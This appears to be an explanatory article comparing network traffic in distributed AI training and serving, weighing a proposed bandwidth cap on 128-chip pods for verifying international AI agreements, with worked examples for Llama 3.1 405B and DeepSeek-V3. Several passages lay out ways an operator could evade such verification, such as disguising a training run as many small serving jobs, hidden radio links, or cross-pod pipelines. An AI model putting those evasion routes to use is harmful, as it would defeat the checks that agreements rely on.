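# How serving large AI models across many chips produces network traffic like that of training

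## How training and serving divide a model over many chips

AI data centers do two main kinds of work. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Serving, or inference, runs the finished model to answer users. Both use accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs or Google's TPUs. A large model needs many accelerators at once because its weights do not fit in the memory of one.

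Accelerators that share a model have to exchange data while they compute. Training has long sent large volumes of this data between machines, while a served model usually fitted inside one machine and sent little beyond it. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes how models grew faster than the memory of single chips, until serving them required a whole cluster. Traffic between machines inside a data center, called east-west traffic, is now a normal part of answering a question.

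### Why a verifier would look at the network

The change matters for proposals to limit AI training by international agreement. Each party would have a reason to cheat, so each would want a way to check on the others. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centers, because the tools for checking their use are not ready. With working tools, the data centers could restart and serve existing models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, uses the term "inference-only verification" for mechanisms meant to establish that monitored chips run only inference from permitted models, and notes growing interest in them among specialists.

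A verifier could read a data center's code to check whether it is training or serving a model, but the operator would resist. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, access to code can expose a model's weights and design, which in some futures a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. A verifier would therefore prefer to classify the work from outside, using sensors that measure power draw and the data rates within and between servers. Scher and Thiergart think an operator could fool many such measurements. For example, a state could slow its training by 20 percent to make it look like inference, and accept the loss. They put more hope in a bandwidth cap, an enforced limit on the data a group of chips may exchange with the outside per second. Whether a cap can separate training from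 serving depends on how much data each has to send, which is determined by the computation.

### What each kind of work computes

A language model is a stack of layers, and most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation, and the length of that list is the model's hidden dimension. In a forward pass, the activations go through the layers in order, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token.

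Training then compares the prediction with the token that really came next and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. A backward pass works through the layers in reverse to calculate each weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. In the gradient update, a program called the optimizer moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Then the next step begins with new text. Training also takes up memory. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a book written at Google DeepMind, calculates in its chapter *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* that training stores about ten bytes per weight when each weight takes two bytes and the optimizer is Adam, a common choice.

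Serving needs only the forward pass, so it has no gradients (Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*). The model first reads the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill. It then generates the answer one token at a time, with a full forward pass for each, in a phase called decode. Attention, the part of a layer that lets each new token take account of all the earlier ones, uses two lists of numbers per earlier token, a key and a value. The model stores these in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them at every step.

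The two phases strain the hardware differently. Prefill is short of arithmetic, and decode is short of memory bandwidth, since each step has to read the weights and the cache again. Meta (2025) aims to deliver the first token within 350 milliseconds and each further one within 25. The cache itself can be large. Ganjihal (2026), in *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference*, gives its size in bytes as

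2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for keys and values, and the heads are parallel units within attention. For Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-weight model with 80 layers, 8 such heads and a head dimension of 128, a prompt of 4,000 tokens leaves a cache of about 1.3 GB. If an operator runs prefill and decode on separate accelerators, the cache has to travel between them.

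### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, every participant holds a copy of the model and works on different data. During training, the copies exchange nothing in the forward pass. In the backward pass, each participant computes its own gradients, which must be averaged across all participants before the weights are updated. This is done with an all-reduce, an exchange that leaves every participant with the sum of all participants' data. The size of this exchange depends on the number of weights, not on how much text the step processed. A model with 70 billion weights has 140 GB of gradients at every step, at two bytes each. The all-reduce can run while the chips are still working on other layers, so it can use slower links. Austin and colleagues describe pure data parallelism as the usual choice for joining groups of chips that have fast links only within each group. In a common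 variant, fully sharded data parallelism, each chip stores a slice of the weights and collects the rest just before use, which increases traffic by half.

Serving also uses data parallelism, but without the exchange between copies that training requires. The operator runs several copies of the model and sends each request to one of them. *Scaling Across Hardware*, a textbook chapter on inference, notes that these copies don't need to communicate. Mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many expert sub-networks per layer, can be an exception, because the copies can duplicate the attention layers but share the experts. According to vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment*, part of the manual for a widely used serving program, such copies have to synchronize in every forward pass, and a copy without requests runs empty passes to keep up with the rest.

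Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices over several accelerators. Each one computes a part of the result, and an all-reduce adds the parts up, once after attention and once after the feed-forward block that makes up the rest of the layer. Serving does this in the same way as the forward pass of training. Xu and colleagues give the volume for a request, leaving aside a smaller exchange at the output, as

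(2L + 1) × tokens × h × b × 2(t − 1)/t,

where L is the number of layers, h the hidden dimension, b the bytes per number and t the number of accelerators. The last factor is the usual cost of an all-reduce among t participants. To test the formula they profiled small Llama models on H100 accelerators, and the counts and sizes of the messages matched it. They sent one request at a time, though. A real service handles many together, which makes each message larger without adding messages.

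These exchanges are small and very frequent. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) reports sizes of 128 KB to 1 MB across its workloads, which center on decode. The next multiplication cannot start until the sum arrives, so the exchanges delay the computation, and Meta finds that they can take up to 30 percent of response time. Engineers therefore prefer to run tensor parallelism over the fastest links they have.

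Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator, or group of accelerators, a run of consecutive layers. The first group passes its activations to the second, and so on. Each boundary between groups needs one transfer per forward pass, while tensor parallelism needs two all-reduces for every layer, so pipelines suit slow links. Training and serving both use pipelines, but in training the backward pass also sends gradients of the activations back across each boundary.

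Expert parallelism places different experts on different accelerators. In each layer, a small router chooses the experts for each token, the token's activation travels to the accelerators that hold them, and the results travel back. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink*, call these two steps dispatch and combine. Each is an all-to-all, in which every accelerator may send different data to every other. Training and serving both perform these exchanges, but at different scales. A decode step handles at most a few hundred tokens per accelerator, far fewer than a training step, so each exchange is smaller. But Choi and colleagues note that serving spreads the experts over more accelerators than training does, to answer quickly, and so sends more of its traffic between machines, while training keeps most of its traffic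 inside them.

| Form | What the accelerators send | How often | Use in serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients, one number per weight | Once per training step | Copies, but no gradients |
| Tensor | Partial sums of activations | Twice per layer and forward pass | Same as training's forward pass |
| Pipeline | Activations | Once per cut and forward pass | Same as training's forward pass |
| Expert | Activations, to the experts and back | Twice per expert layer and forward pass | Same pattern, often over more accelerators |

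Long prompts have led to another form, context parallelism, which splits the text across accelerators and passes keys and values or queries between them. Meta uses it in serving, and it is also used in training.

Only the exchange of gradients is unique to training, and even some of that traffic is hard to recognize from outside. In a tensor-parallel or pipelined model, the activation gradients that flow backward are as large as the activations that flowed forward, so byte counts alone would not distinguish the two. Weight gradients are easier to recognize because their volume grows with the size of the model.

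### Where a meter can sit

A node is one server, usually with up to eight accelerators. Inside an H100 node, each accelerator can send about 450 GB/s to its neighbors over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between chips. Many documents give 900 GB/s for NVLink because they add both directions. Between nodes, each accelerator can send about 50 GB/s over Ethernet or InfiniBand, according to Choi and colleagues. The fast links form the scale-up network, and the slower ones form the scale-out network.

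In newer systems, the scale-up network extends beyond a single node. Li and colleagues describe racks of 72 Blackwell accelerators in which each can send 900 GB/s to any other in the rack, but only 100 GB/s outside it. Bandwidth still drops by a factor of nine, but now at the edge of the rack rather than the node.

A verifier could measure traffic at the boundary of a node, a rack or a replica. The node boundary is where the network cables leave the server. The rack boundary encloses only a few nodes in an older cluster, but in a 72-accelerator rack it coincides with the end of the fast network. A replica is one complete working copy of a model, with all the accelerators it runs on. An inspector can see where a node or rack physically ends, but the operator's software determines the size of a replica, which may fill half a node or many racks. To measure traffic at a replica's boundary, a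 verifier has to learn which accelerators work together, either from the operator or from the traffic itself.

### Sixteen chips in two nodes

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of boundary matters. Suppose a model without experts has 128 layers, a hidden dimension of 16,384 and 400 billion weights of two bytes each, which take up 800 GB. A node of eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, so one replica needs two nodes, or 16 accelerators. The replica decodes answers for 64 users at once, at 25 steps per second.

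vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* covers exactly this hardware and gives two ways to use it. The common one is tensor parallelism over the eight accelerators in each node and a pipeline of two stages across the nodes. One token's activation is 32,768 bytes, so 64 of them make 2.1 MB. Each node holds 64 layers and performs 128 all-reduces of that size per step. By the formula above, each accelerator sends 470 MB per step, or about 12 GB/s, and the eight in a node together send 94 GB/s. Between the nodes there is one hand-off per step. Xu and colleagues count two tensors in each hand-off, which makes 4.2 MB, or 0.1 GB/s. Inside the node the workload looks about 900 times as heavy as it does at the node's edge.

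The other way is tensor parallelism over all 16 accelerators. Every all-reduce then spans both nodes, and there are 256 of them per step. Each node has to send the other at least 13 GB/s, or about 25 GB/s if the accelerators pass their data around in a single ring. Changing this setting increases the traffic between the nodes by a factor of at least 128, even though the model, the users and the answers stay the same. This setting is not unusual, and vLLM's guidance is that tensor parallelism can extend across nodes where the links between them are good.

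| Where the meter sits | Tensor 8, pipeline 2 | Tensor 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a node, per accelerator | 12 GB/s | mostly within a total of 25 GB/s |
| Edge of a node | 0.1 GB/s | 13 to 25 GB/s |
| Edge of the replica | about 6 KB/s | about 6 KB/s |

The bottom row hardly depends on the arrangement because only text leaves the replica, here 1,600 tokens per second at perhaps four bytes each, before packet overhead. Incoming prompts add to that traffic, and prefill adds to the internal figures because every prompt token goes through the same exchanges. The traffic crossing a rack boundary would match the bottom row if both nodes were in one rack, and the middle row if they were in separate racks.

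Training the same model would send far more traffic out of each copy. At ten bytes per weight, a training copy needs 4 TB of memory, so at least 50 accelerators. Suppose it has 64, finishes a step every 20 seconds, and shares gradients with many other copies at each step. The gradients total 800 GB, and an all-reduce among many copies makes each copy send nearly twice that per step, or about 80 GB/s. That is some ten million times what leaves the serving replica. But spread evenly over the training copy's eight nodes, the gradient traffic is 10 GB/s per node, which is less than the serving replica sends between its two nodes under the second arrangement.

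## The 2024 proposal to cap bandwidth between pods of 128 chips

In the sixteen-chip example, training sent millions of times more data than serving across the edge of a replica, but it could send less than serving across the edge of a node. A bandwidth cap can therefore separate training from serving only if it applies at a boundary that encloses whole replicas. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart proposed drawing that boundary around pods of 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and almost no capacity between pods. They built on earlier proposals that used the need for fast links in other ways.

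### Fast links in the earlier proposals

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme for governments to check each other's large training runs. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, the operator would keep a record of every training run, and inspectors would check for a sample of chips that the snapshots match the records. The scheme covers "ML chips", which Shavit defines as specialized accelerators with high bandwidth between chips, such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100 or Google's TPUs. The definition excludes gaming GPUs, which have slower connections, so inspectors would not need to check people's own computers. Shavit mentions serving only when discussing the scheme's limitations. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy the weights and run them on gaming GPUs, because inference needs "far lower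 inter-chip communication bandwidth". Shavit does not quantify the difference, and the scheme does not depend on it, because nobody would measure network traffic.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a cloud company that rents out accelerators can learn about a customer's work without reading the code or data. Its table of observable attributes includes the bandwidth used between servers and within them. According to the table, large training workloads require high bandwidth between servers, and different patterns of communication correspond to different kinds of work. For traffic within servers, the table mentions only the patterns. A customer could disguise either kind of traffic, though this might make the work substantially less efficient.

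The table has no entry on how much bandwidth serving uses. A cloud company that sees heavy traffic between servers can conclude that the customer is training only if serving produces lighter traffic, and Heim and colleagues don't argue that it does. They also expect a large training run to exchange little data with outside networks such as the internet. Heavy traffic at the outer edge of a data center would therefore point toward serving, since users' questions and the model's answers pass through there. They warn that all such signatures depend on the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the hardware, so anyone who relies on them has to keep updating them.

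The idea of restricting traffic, rather than observing it, has a separate history. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) traces one version to a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls. In that version, chips could exchange less than 1 GB/s with chips outside a preauthorized pod. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, described a similar mechanism called the "fixed set", in which a chip would communicate quickly with a selected number of preauthorized chips in its pod and slowly with any others.

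Such limits are meant to stop anyone from combining enough chips for frontier training. This reasoning requires only that frontier training needs a large cluster with fast links. Serving matters only as a possible drawback, since the pods might be too small for useful models. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also start from training and call high bandwidth between accelerators a key requirement for it. They suggest encrypting the connections between components, which could help verify how a cluster is put together and, if regulations called for it, limit how many accelerators can work together. They add that any such mechanism has to suit the many network layouts that AI developers use.

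### A switch on the pod's connection

Scher and Thiergart reused the pod from the fixed set for a second purpose. Capping its bandwidth would show that its chips are not part of a large training run, while still letting it serve a model to users. Unlike the fixed set, this depends on the claim that a pod can serve efficiently while exchanging very little data with anything outside it.

The proposal would enforce the cap with networking equipment. By the proposal's estimate, equipment for existing chips would take one or two years, while chips with built-in limits would take three to five and would have to replace the chips now in use. Each pod would connect to the outside through a device with a physical switch that selects either an ordinary data center speed, such as 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s), or about 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s). Inspectors and cameras could check the switch's position without seeing any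 code or weights. The operator could use the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, to load a new model.

Inspectors would also have to make sure that a pod has no other connection. A hidden radio link of 500 Mb/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, could let a pod join a distributed training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that each pod might sit in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

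The proposal sets no limit on bandwidth inside a pod. According to the proposal, chips there exchange heavy traffic in both training and serving, so an observer probably could not tell the two apart from traffic within a pod or server. Its claim that they differ applies only to data that has to cross the pod's edge. The proposal states that "inference does not use data parallelism", meaning that served copies of a model, unlike copies in training, have no gradients to share. If every copy fits inside a pod, only tokens need to cross the edge during serving.

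They also doubt that the number of chips would reveal a training run. Heim and colleagues consider it a strong hint, and one that a cloud customer can hardly falsify, because the cloud company assigns the chips. Under a treaty, however, a government may control every chip in the data center and can present one large run as many small jobs. A cap would make this trick much less useful, because the small jobs could not exchange gradients fast enough to act as one.

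### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

To choose the limit, Scher and Thiergart used the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. They wanted a low estimate of the bandwidth needed for training and a high estimate for serving, to see whether a gap remained under unfavorable assumptions.

Meta did most of the model's pretraining with 128 H100s for each data-parallel copy, and the proposal uses the same number as its pod size. In each step, a pod processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. The whole run processed about 16 million tokens per step, which implies about 128 pods and 16,000 chips. Each step took about 6.2 seconds.

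At two bytes each, the gradients come to about 812 GB. The calculation assumes that every pod sends its gradients to a central server, which averages them and sends the result back. Each pod then has to send and receive the full set once per step:

812 GB ÷ 6.2 s = 131 GB/s in each direction.

This is a low estimate for conventional training. In the more common ring exchange, each pod would send nearly twice as much.

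For serving, they count only the text. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. Meta reported a prefill speed of about 5,000 tokens per second on 16 accelerators. Scaled up to 128 accelerators, this makes 40,000 tokens per second:

40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second, or 85 KB/s.

This data flows into the pod. Decode is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 accelerators, or 17 KB/s flowing out. As a check, Scher and Thiergart also calculated that a pod took in text at 45 KB/s during training. They used the highest of the three figures, which means the gradients need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as the tokens.

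The serving figure is the weaker of the two inputs. Scher and Thiergart multiplied a measurement on 16 chips by eight, although a larger group may well process more tokens per chip, and they call this a major source of error. Techniques such as storing the weights at lower precision also raise throughput. Even if a pod served a hundred times as many tokens as they assumed, its traffic would be 8.5 MB/s, still 15,000 times less than the gradient traffic. Without compression, the 8.5 MB/s would be 68 times the 125 KB/s that their cap allows. They expect that compression could shrink each token to less than one bit, which would cut the traffic by a factor of at least 17.

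Ansari writes that the literature contains no quantitative analysis of which thresholds would prevent frontier training but allow legitimate high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart's calculation begins to address a narrower problem, because they estimate the traffic for only one permitted use, serving text. They offer their limit as a demonstration. Other researchers tested and redesigned the cap in 2026.

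### Why the cap is so close to the token traffic

The original Llama run's traffic of 131 GB/s per pod is about 1.5 million times the token traffic of 85 KB/s, so a cap could in principle be set well above the token traffic. Scher and Thiergart aim to make large training runs take something like 100 times as long, not to make them impossible. Slowing the Llama run by that much would, by simple division, require a cap of about 1.3 GB/s per pod, a figure they do not give but which follows from theirs. That cap would still be 15,000 times the token traffic.

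The proposed cap is 10,000 times lower. At 125 KB/s, sending one set of gradients would take 6.5 million seconds, or about 75 days, for a step that originally took 6.2 seconds. This figure is also derived. The proposal gives 75 days as the time needed to load the model into a pod, which involves the same amount of data. That loading time is the reason the switch has a fast position.

The effect of the older 1 GB/s limit depends heavily on whether it applies to a whole pod or to each chip. If it covers all of a pod's traffic, it would slow the Llama run by a factor of about 130. If it applies to each chip, the pod's 128 chips could send 128 GB/s in total, and the run would hardly slow down.

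The factor of 10,000 comes from research on distributed training, which aims to train one model across groups of chips with slow connections between them. In a method called DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy for many steps and then shares only the accumulated change in the weights. Scher and Thiergart cite a test on a model with 150 million weights, in which exchanging data every 500 steps worked about as well as conventional training. On a model with 1.1 billion weights, exchanging every 125 steps gave slightly worse results than conventional training, and exchanging every 500 steps gave worse results still. From these tests and an experiment with 7 billion weights, they conclude that developers could probably exchange data 100 times less often. Other researchers compressed gradients 117-fold without harming the result, although this was in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished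 model.

The two savings multiply, reducing the Llama run's traffic from 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s. Slowing the run a hundredfold then requires a cap of 131 KB/s, which the proposal rounds to 1 Mb/s.

| Training method to be slowed | Traffic per pod at full speed | Cap for a hundredfold slowdown | Cap relative to token traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional data parallelism | 131 GB/s | 1.3 GB/s | 15,000 times |
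| Exchanges 100 times rarer | 1.3 GB/s | 13 MB/s | 150 times |
| Also 100 times smaller | 13 MB/s | 131 KB/s | 1.5 times |

The margin therefore shrinks from 1.5 million to 1.5. Scher and Thiergart admit that the adjustment is rough, because nobody had combined these savings on a model as large as Llama, and they may not simply multiply. A more optimistic verifier could choose a looser cap. But research has been moving in the direction Scher and Thiergart feared. By 2026, Ansari reports, startups had pretrained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the long-term usefulness of fixed sets increasingly questionable for this reason, and adds that a developer could divide a run into small tasks that each obey the limit on cluster size.

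Scher and Thiergart think such advances are unlikely to close the gap between gradient and token traffic, though the cap may have to change over time. There is little room to lower it, because the current cap of 125 KB/s is only 1.5 times their estimate of the token traffic. A stricter cap would slow down serving unless operators compressed the text.

The cap also determines what else a served model can send. Moving the 1.3 GB cache of a 4,000-token prompt to another pod would take one second at 1.3 GB/s and almost three hours at 125 KB/s. Images and video could also exceed the lower cap. To handle these, Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting most pods to text and putting a few under additional oversight, but they are unsure how well this would work.

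A cap might also do little to slow training in which developers use a model to generate data and then train on that data. Generating data is ordinary inference, so capped pods could do it at full speed. If it took up most of the computing, the weight updates would be a small remainder that slower links might not delay by much.

### Pipelines across pods

The 131 GB/s figure applies only to data-parallel training, and Scher and Thiergart say that a proper limit must account for other ways to divide the work. They separately make a rough check for pipeline parallelism, in which pods would send each other activations instead of the gradients of all the weights.

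Suppose an operator declares that each of its 128 pods is serving its own copy of a model, but the pods actually form a single pipeline that is training a model 128 times as deep as Llama. The model has a hidden dimension of only 5,000, which the operator chose to keep the activations small. At two bytes per number, each token's activation is 10,000 bytes, so a cap of 125 KB/s lets 12.5 tokens through per second. Even if the operator compressed the activations a hundredfold, the pipeline would process only 1,250 tokens per second. The Llama run processed 2.6 million per second, about 2,000 times as many.

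The cap therefore stops this form of cheating. Scher and Thiergart see some risk that new architectures will need much smaller activations. They also note that the hidden dimension grows more slowly than model size, so a developer could train a much larger model with only moderately more traffic between stages.

But a serving pipeline that crosses the edge of a pod would run into the same limit. In Llama 3.1 405B, each token's activation takes up 32,768 bytes, as in the sixteen-chip example. At the 40,000 tokens per second assumed above, the traffic across the edge would be 1.3 GB/s, which is about 10,000 times the proposed cap and would use up even the looser cap of 1.3 GB/s. Conventional training produces only 100 times as much gradient traffic, and Scher and Thiergart put the most bandwidth-efficient distributed training at 13 MB/s, about a hundredth of the serving traffic. If a served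 model spreads over more than one pod, a cap strict enough to slow such training will stop the serving first.

Scher and Thiergart briefly consider a network in which data can flow in only one direction between the stages of a pipeline. This would let a served model's activations through but prevent gradients from returning during training. It would probably require custom equipment, and they don't know how easily an operator could get around it.

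### The choice of 128 chips

The cap's effect on serving thus depends on whether a replica fits into a pod. Scher and Thiergart estimated that some of the best models of 2024 needed around ten chips just to hold their weights. They expected serving to be more efficient on larger groups of "perhaps around 128 chips". They argued that a pod should be large enough for efficient serving but not much larger, because a large pod could carry out a large training run by itself.

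The proposal took the 128-chip figure from Meta's training setup, while its measurements of serving came from 16 chips. It had no measurements of a model served on 128 chips, and it notes that little public data existed about large inference clusters. A pod of 128 seems large enough for Llama 3.1 405B, since it has room for eight of the 16-chip setups that Meta measured. Those measurements are much weaker evidence about models that operators spread over more chips to gain speed, or about mixture-of-experts models, whose experts may occupy many nodes.

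If replicas grow, an inspector could allow larger pods, and Scher and Thiergart count the ease of changing such limits as an advantage of networking equipment. But larger pods weaken the restriction on training. The Llama run used enough chips to fill about 128 pods. If speed grows in proportion to the number of chips, a single pod working alone would need roughly 128 times as long to repeat the run, which just meets the aim of a hundredfold slowdown. A pod of 256 chips would need only 64 times as long, and one of 512 chips 32 times, however strict the cap on its outside connection.

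## DeepSeek-V3, one model both trained and served across many nodes

Scher and Thiergart calculated their cap for Llama 3.1 405B, in which every token passes through every weight. Many leading models now use experts instead. If a layer's experts occupy several nodes, every token causes traffic between machines in both training and serving. The two amounts can be compared for DeepSeek-V3 because the Chinese company DeepSeek has described both how it trained the model and how it serves it. Most of the numbers come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later account of the hardware by Zhao, Deng and colleagues.

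The model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 accelerators and also serves it on H800s. The H800 resembles the H100 but has slower NVLink connections for regulatory reasons. Each node holds eight accelerators, and each can send the others about 160 GB/s in practice. For traffic between nodes, each accelerator has its own InfiniBand card, which can send 50 GB/s in theory and about 40 GB/s in practice.

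Using few weights per token reduces arithmetic but not communication. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. An accelerator can therefore process many more tokens per second, and each token requires its own exchange of data with the experts.

### One layer's exchange

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. The first three have an ordinary feed-forward block, and each of the other 58 has 256 routed experts plus one shared expert that every token uses. In training, DeepSeek spread each layer's routed experts over 64 accelerators in eight nodes, with four on each accelerator and 32 on each node.

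The exchange begins with routing. A token reaches the layer as an activation *u* of 7,168 numbers. For each expert *i*, the router multiplies *u* with a vector *e* that represents the expert and turns the result into an affinity score between 0 and 1:

s(i) = sigmoid(u · e(i)).

The token goes to the eight experts with the highest scores, but those experts may be on at most four nodes. To choose the nodes, the router adds up the two highest scores on each node and keeps the four nodes with the largest sums. During training, DeepSeek adjusts the ranking after every step so that overloaded experts receive fewer tokens and idle ones receive more.

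Next, in dispatch, the accelerator that holds the token converts the token's activation to one byte per number, or 7,168 bytes in total. It sends one copy over InfiniBand to each chosen node, where the accelerator in the same position forwards it over NVLink to the accelerators that hold the chosen experts. With eight experts on four nodes, each copy serves two experts on average, so sending a separate copy to every expert would double the InfiniBand traffic. DeepSeek limited the number of nodes per token to get this saving.

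The experts then do their computation in parallel, and the layer needs a weighted sum of their results:

output = u + shared expert(u) + Σ g(i) × expert i(u),

where the sum runs over the eight chosen experts and g(i) is the score of expert *i* divided by the total of the eight scores.

In the combine step, each visited node adds up the results of its own experts and returns a single sum over InfiniBand. DeepSeek uses two bytes per number to preserve accuracy, so the sum takes up 14,336 bytes. Sending a token to another node and returning the result therefore moves 21,504 bytes per layer. Over 58 layers, that adds up to 1.25 MB for a token that takes up 17 bits as text.

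Training repeats the exchange in the backward pass. The gradients of the activations travel to the experts and back along the same paths, again with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Each token therefore causes twice as much expert traffic in training as it would in the forward pass alone.

### How DeepSeek spreads the served model

DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate accelerators and divides the model differently for each. The prefill unit has four nodes with 32 accelerators in total. Each accelerator holds eight routed experts plus a duplicate of one that is in heavy demand, and DeepSeek changes the duplicates as demand shifts, for example every ten minutes. As in training, the accelerators send one copy of a token to each destination node over InfiniBand, then forward it within the node over NVLink.

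The decode unit is much larger. In the December 2024 design, it had 320 accelerators across 40 nodes, and each accelerator held a single expert. By early 2025, DeepSeek had reduced it to 144 accelerators across 18 nodes, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces DeepSeek's overview of its serving system.

The unit is this large because each token uses only eight of 256 experts. Suppose that every accelerator contributes 32 tokens to a decode step. Each expert would then receive an average of eight tokens if the model ran on a single node of eight accelerators, compared with 144 tokens on the full unit of 144 accelerators. An accelerator can read an expert's weights from memory once for all the tokens that have arrived, so the larger unit processes far more tokens per read. However, nearly all of the expert traffic then has to cross between nodes.

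Decode also gives up the saving from forwarding, and sends each token directly to every accelerator that holds one of its experts. During training, forwarding tokens and adding up results occupied up to 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each H800. Zhao and colleagues add that the network cards handle all of the direct transfers in decode, which leaves the processors free for the model. Without forwarding, a token can need eight copies per layer, compared with at most four in each of the forward and backward passes of training. The total traffic per token happens to be the same, up to 10 MB, for the single forward pass of decode and for the two passes of training combined.

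### Bytes per second in training, prefill and decode

The traffic per second depends on how fast each accelerator processes tokens. For training, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 180,000 accelerator-hours per trillion tokens, or 1,543 tokens per second per accelerator. Zhao and colleagues measured 272.8 billion tokens per day on the 2,048 accelerators, which is nearly the same rate per accelerator.

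The serving speeds used here come from a public benchmark by the developers of SGLang, another widely used serving program, who rebuilt DeepSeek's design on 96 H100s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second per node for 2,000-token prompts. With eight accelerators per node, each processes about 6,540 tokens per second in prefill and 2,790 in decode. The estimates below combine these speeds with DeepSeek's layouts and number formats. 智东西 (2025), a Chinese news outlet, reported from DeepSeek's overview that the company's services use the same precision as training.

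| | Training | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per accelerator | 1,543 | 6,540 | 2,790 |
| Passes per token | Forward and backward | Forward | Forward |
| Copies leaving the node, per layer and pass | 3.5 to 4 | 2.4 to 3 | 7.6 to 8 |
| Traffic per token | 8.7 to 10 MB | 2.9 to 3.7 MB | 9.4 to 10 MB |
| Traffic per accelerator | 13 to 15 GB/s | 19 to 24 GB/s | 26 to 28 GB/s |

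The ranges reflect how often a token's experts are on its own node. In training, when a token's experts are spread over four of eight nodes, its own node is one of the four about half the time, so it needs 3.5 copies on average. In prefill, the unit has only four nodes, so at most three others can receive a copy. In decode, about one expert in 18 is on the token's own node, and the upper figure applies if traffic to that expert also goes through the network card.

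Training, prefill and decode therefore send traffic of the same order of magnitude between nodes, and serving probably sends more than training. The estimates for a whole node are about 110 to 120 GB/s in training, 150 to 200 GB/s in prefill and 210 to 220 GB/s in decode. The dense model in the sixteen-chip example sent at most 25 GB/s across the node boundary. A bandwidth cap at that boundary tight enough to slow DeepSeek's training would slow serving at these speeds at least as much.

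These estimates depend on some uncertain inputs. The serving speeds come from a benchmark on H100s, and a real service has quiet hours that lower its average speed. Traffic falls in proportion to speed, so a decode cluster running at half the benchmark's speed would send about 14 GB/s per accelerator, the same as training. Other operators have measured different speeds. For example, vLLM reached 2,200 tokens per second on each H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, which would mean 22 GB/s with DeepSeek's layout.

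The prefill figure also depends on whether accelerators forward data over NVLink. Zhao and colleagues write that online inference uses only the network cards, without forwarding, but the technical report describes forwarding for prefill. Without it, the benchmark's prefill speed would require at least 49 GB/s per accelerator, almost the full theoretical capacity of the card. Forwarding is therefore much more plausible for prefill, and the table is based on it.

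The training estimate of 13 to 15 GB/s may be too low. According to the technical report, communication between nodes would take about as long as computation if the two did not overlap. But at the 40 GB/s that the cards achieve in practice, the estimated traffic would keep them busy less than 40 percent of the time. Either the exchange runs slower than 40 GB/s in a real training run, or the accelerators send more than estimated. The gap between training and serving is therefore too small to say with confidence which sends more.

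### The gradients are a small part of the traffic

The training traffic described so far excludes the exchange of weight gradients. The size of that exchange depends on how many weights each accelerator holds. Based on the model's dimensions, the routed experts have about 654 billion weights, and attention and everything else have about 17 billion.

DeepSeek divided the layers into a pipeline of 16 stages and the experts of each stage among 64 accelerators. One copy of the experts therefore takes 1,024 accelerators, and the cluster had room for two. Only the experts are divided within a stage, so an accelerator's share of a stage is 0.64 billion expert weights and all 1.1 billion of the other weights. DeepSeek's pipeline method, DualPipe, feeds data in from both ends, which requires two copies of the weights and raises the total to about 3.4 billion per accelerator.

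DeepSeek stores gradients at four bytes per number. If each accelerator sends a gradient and later a two-byte updated value for every weight it holds, it sends about 20 GB per step. Zhao and colleagues measured 19.9 seconds per step, so the average is about 1 GB/s per accelerator. This estimate is probably too high, because accelerators in the same node can exchange part of the data over NVLink, but it is still only about 7 percent of the expert traffic. The pipeline adds about 0.7 GB/s if its stages pass on activations at two bytes per number.

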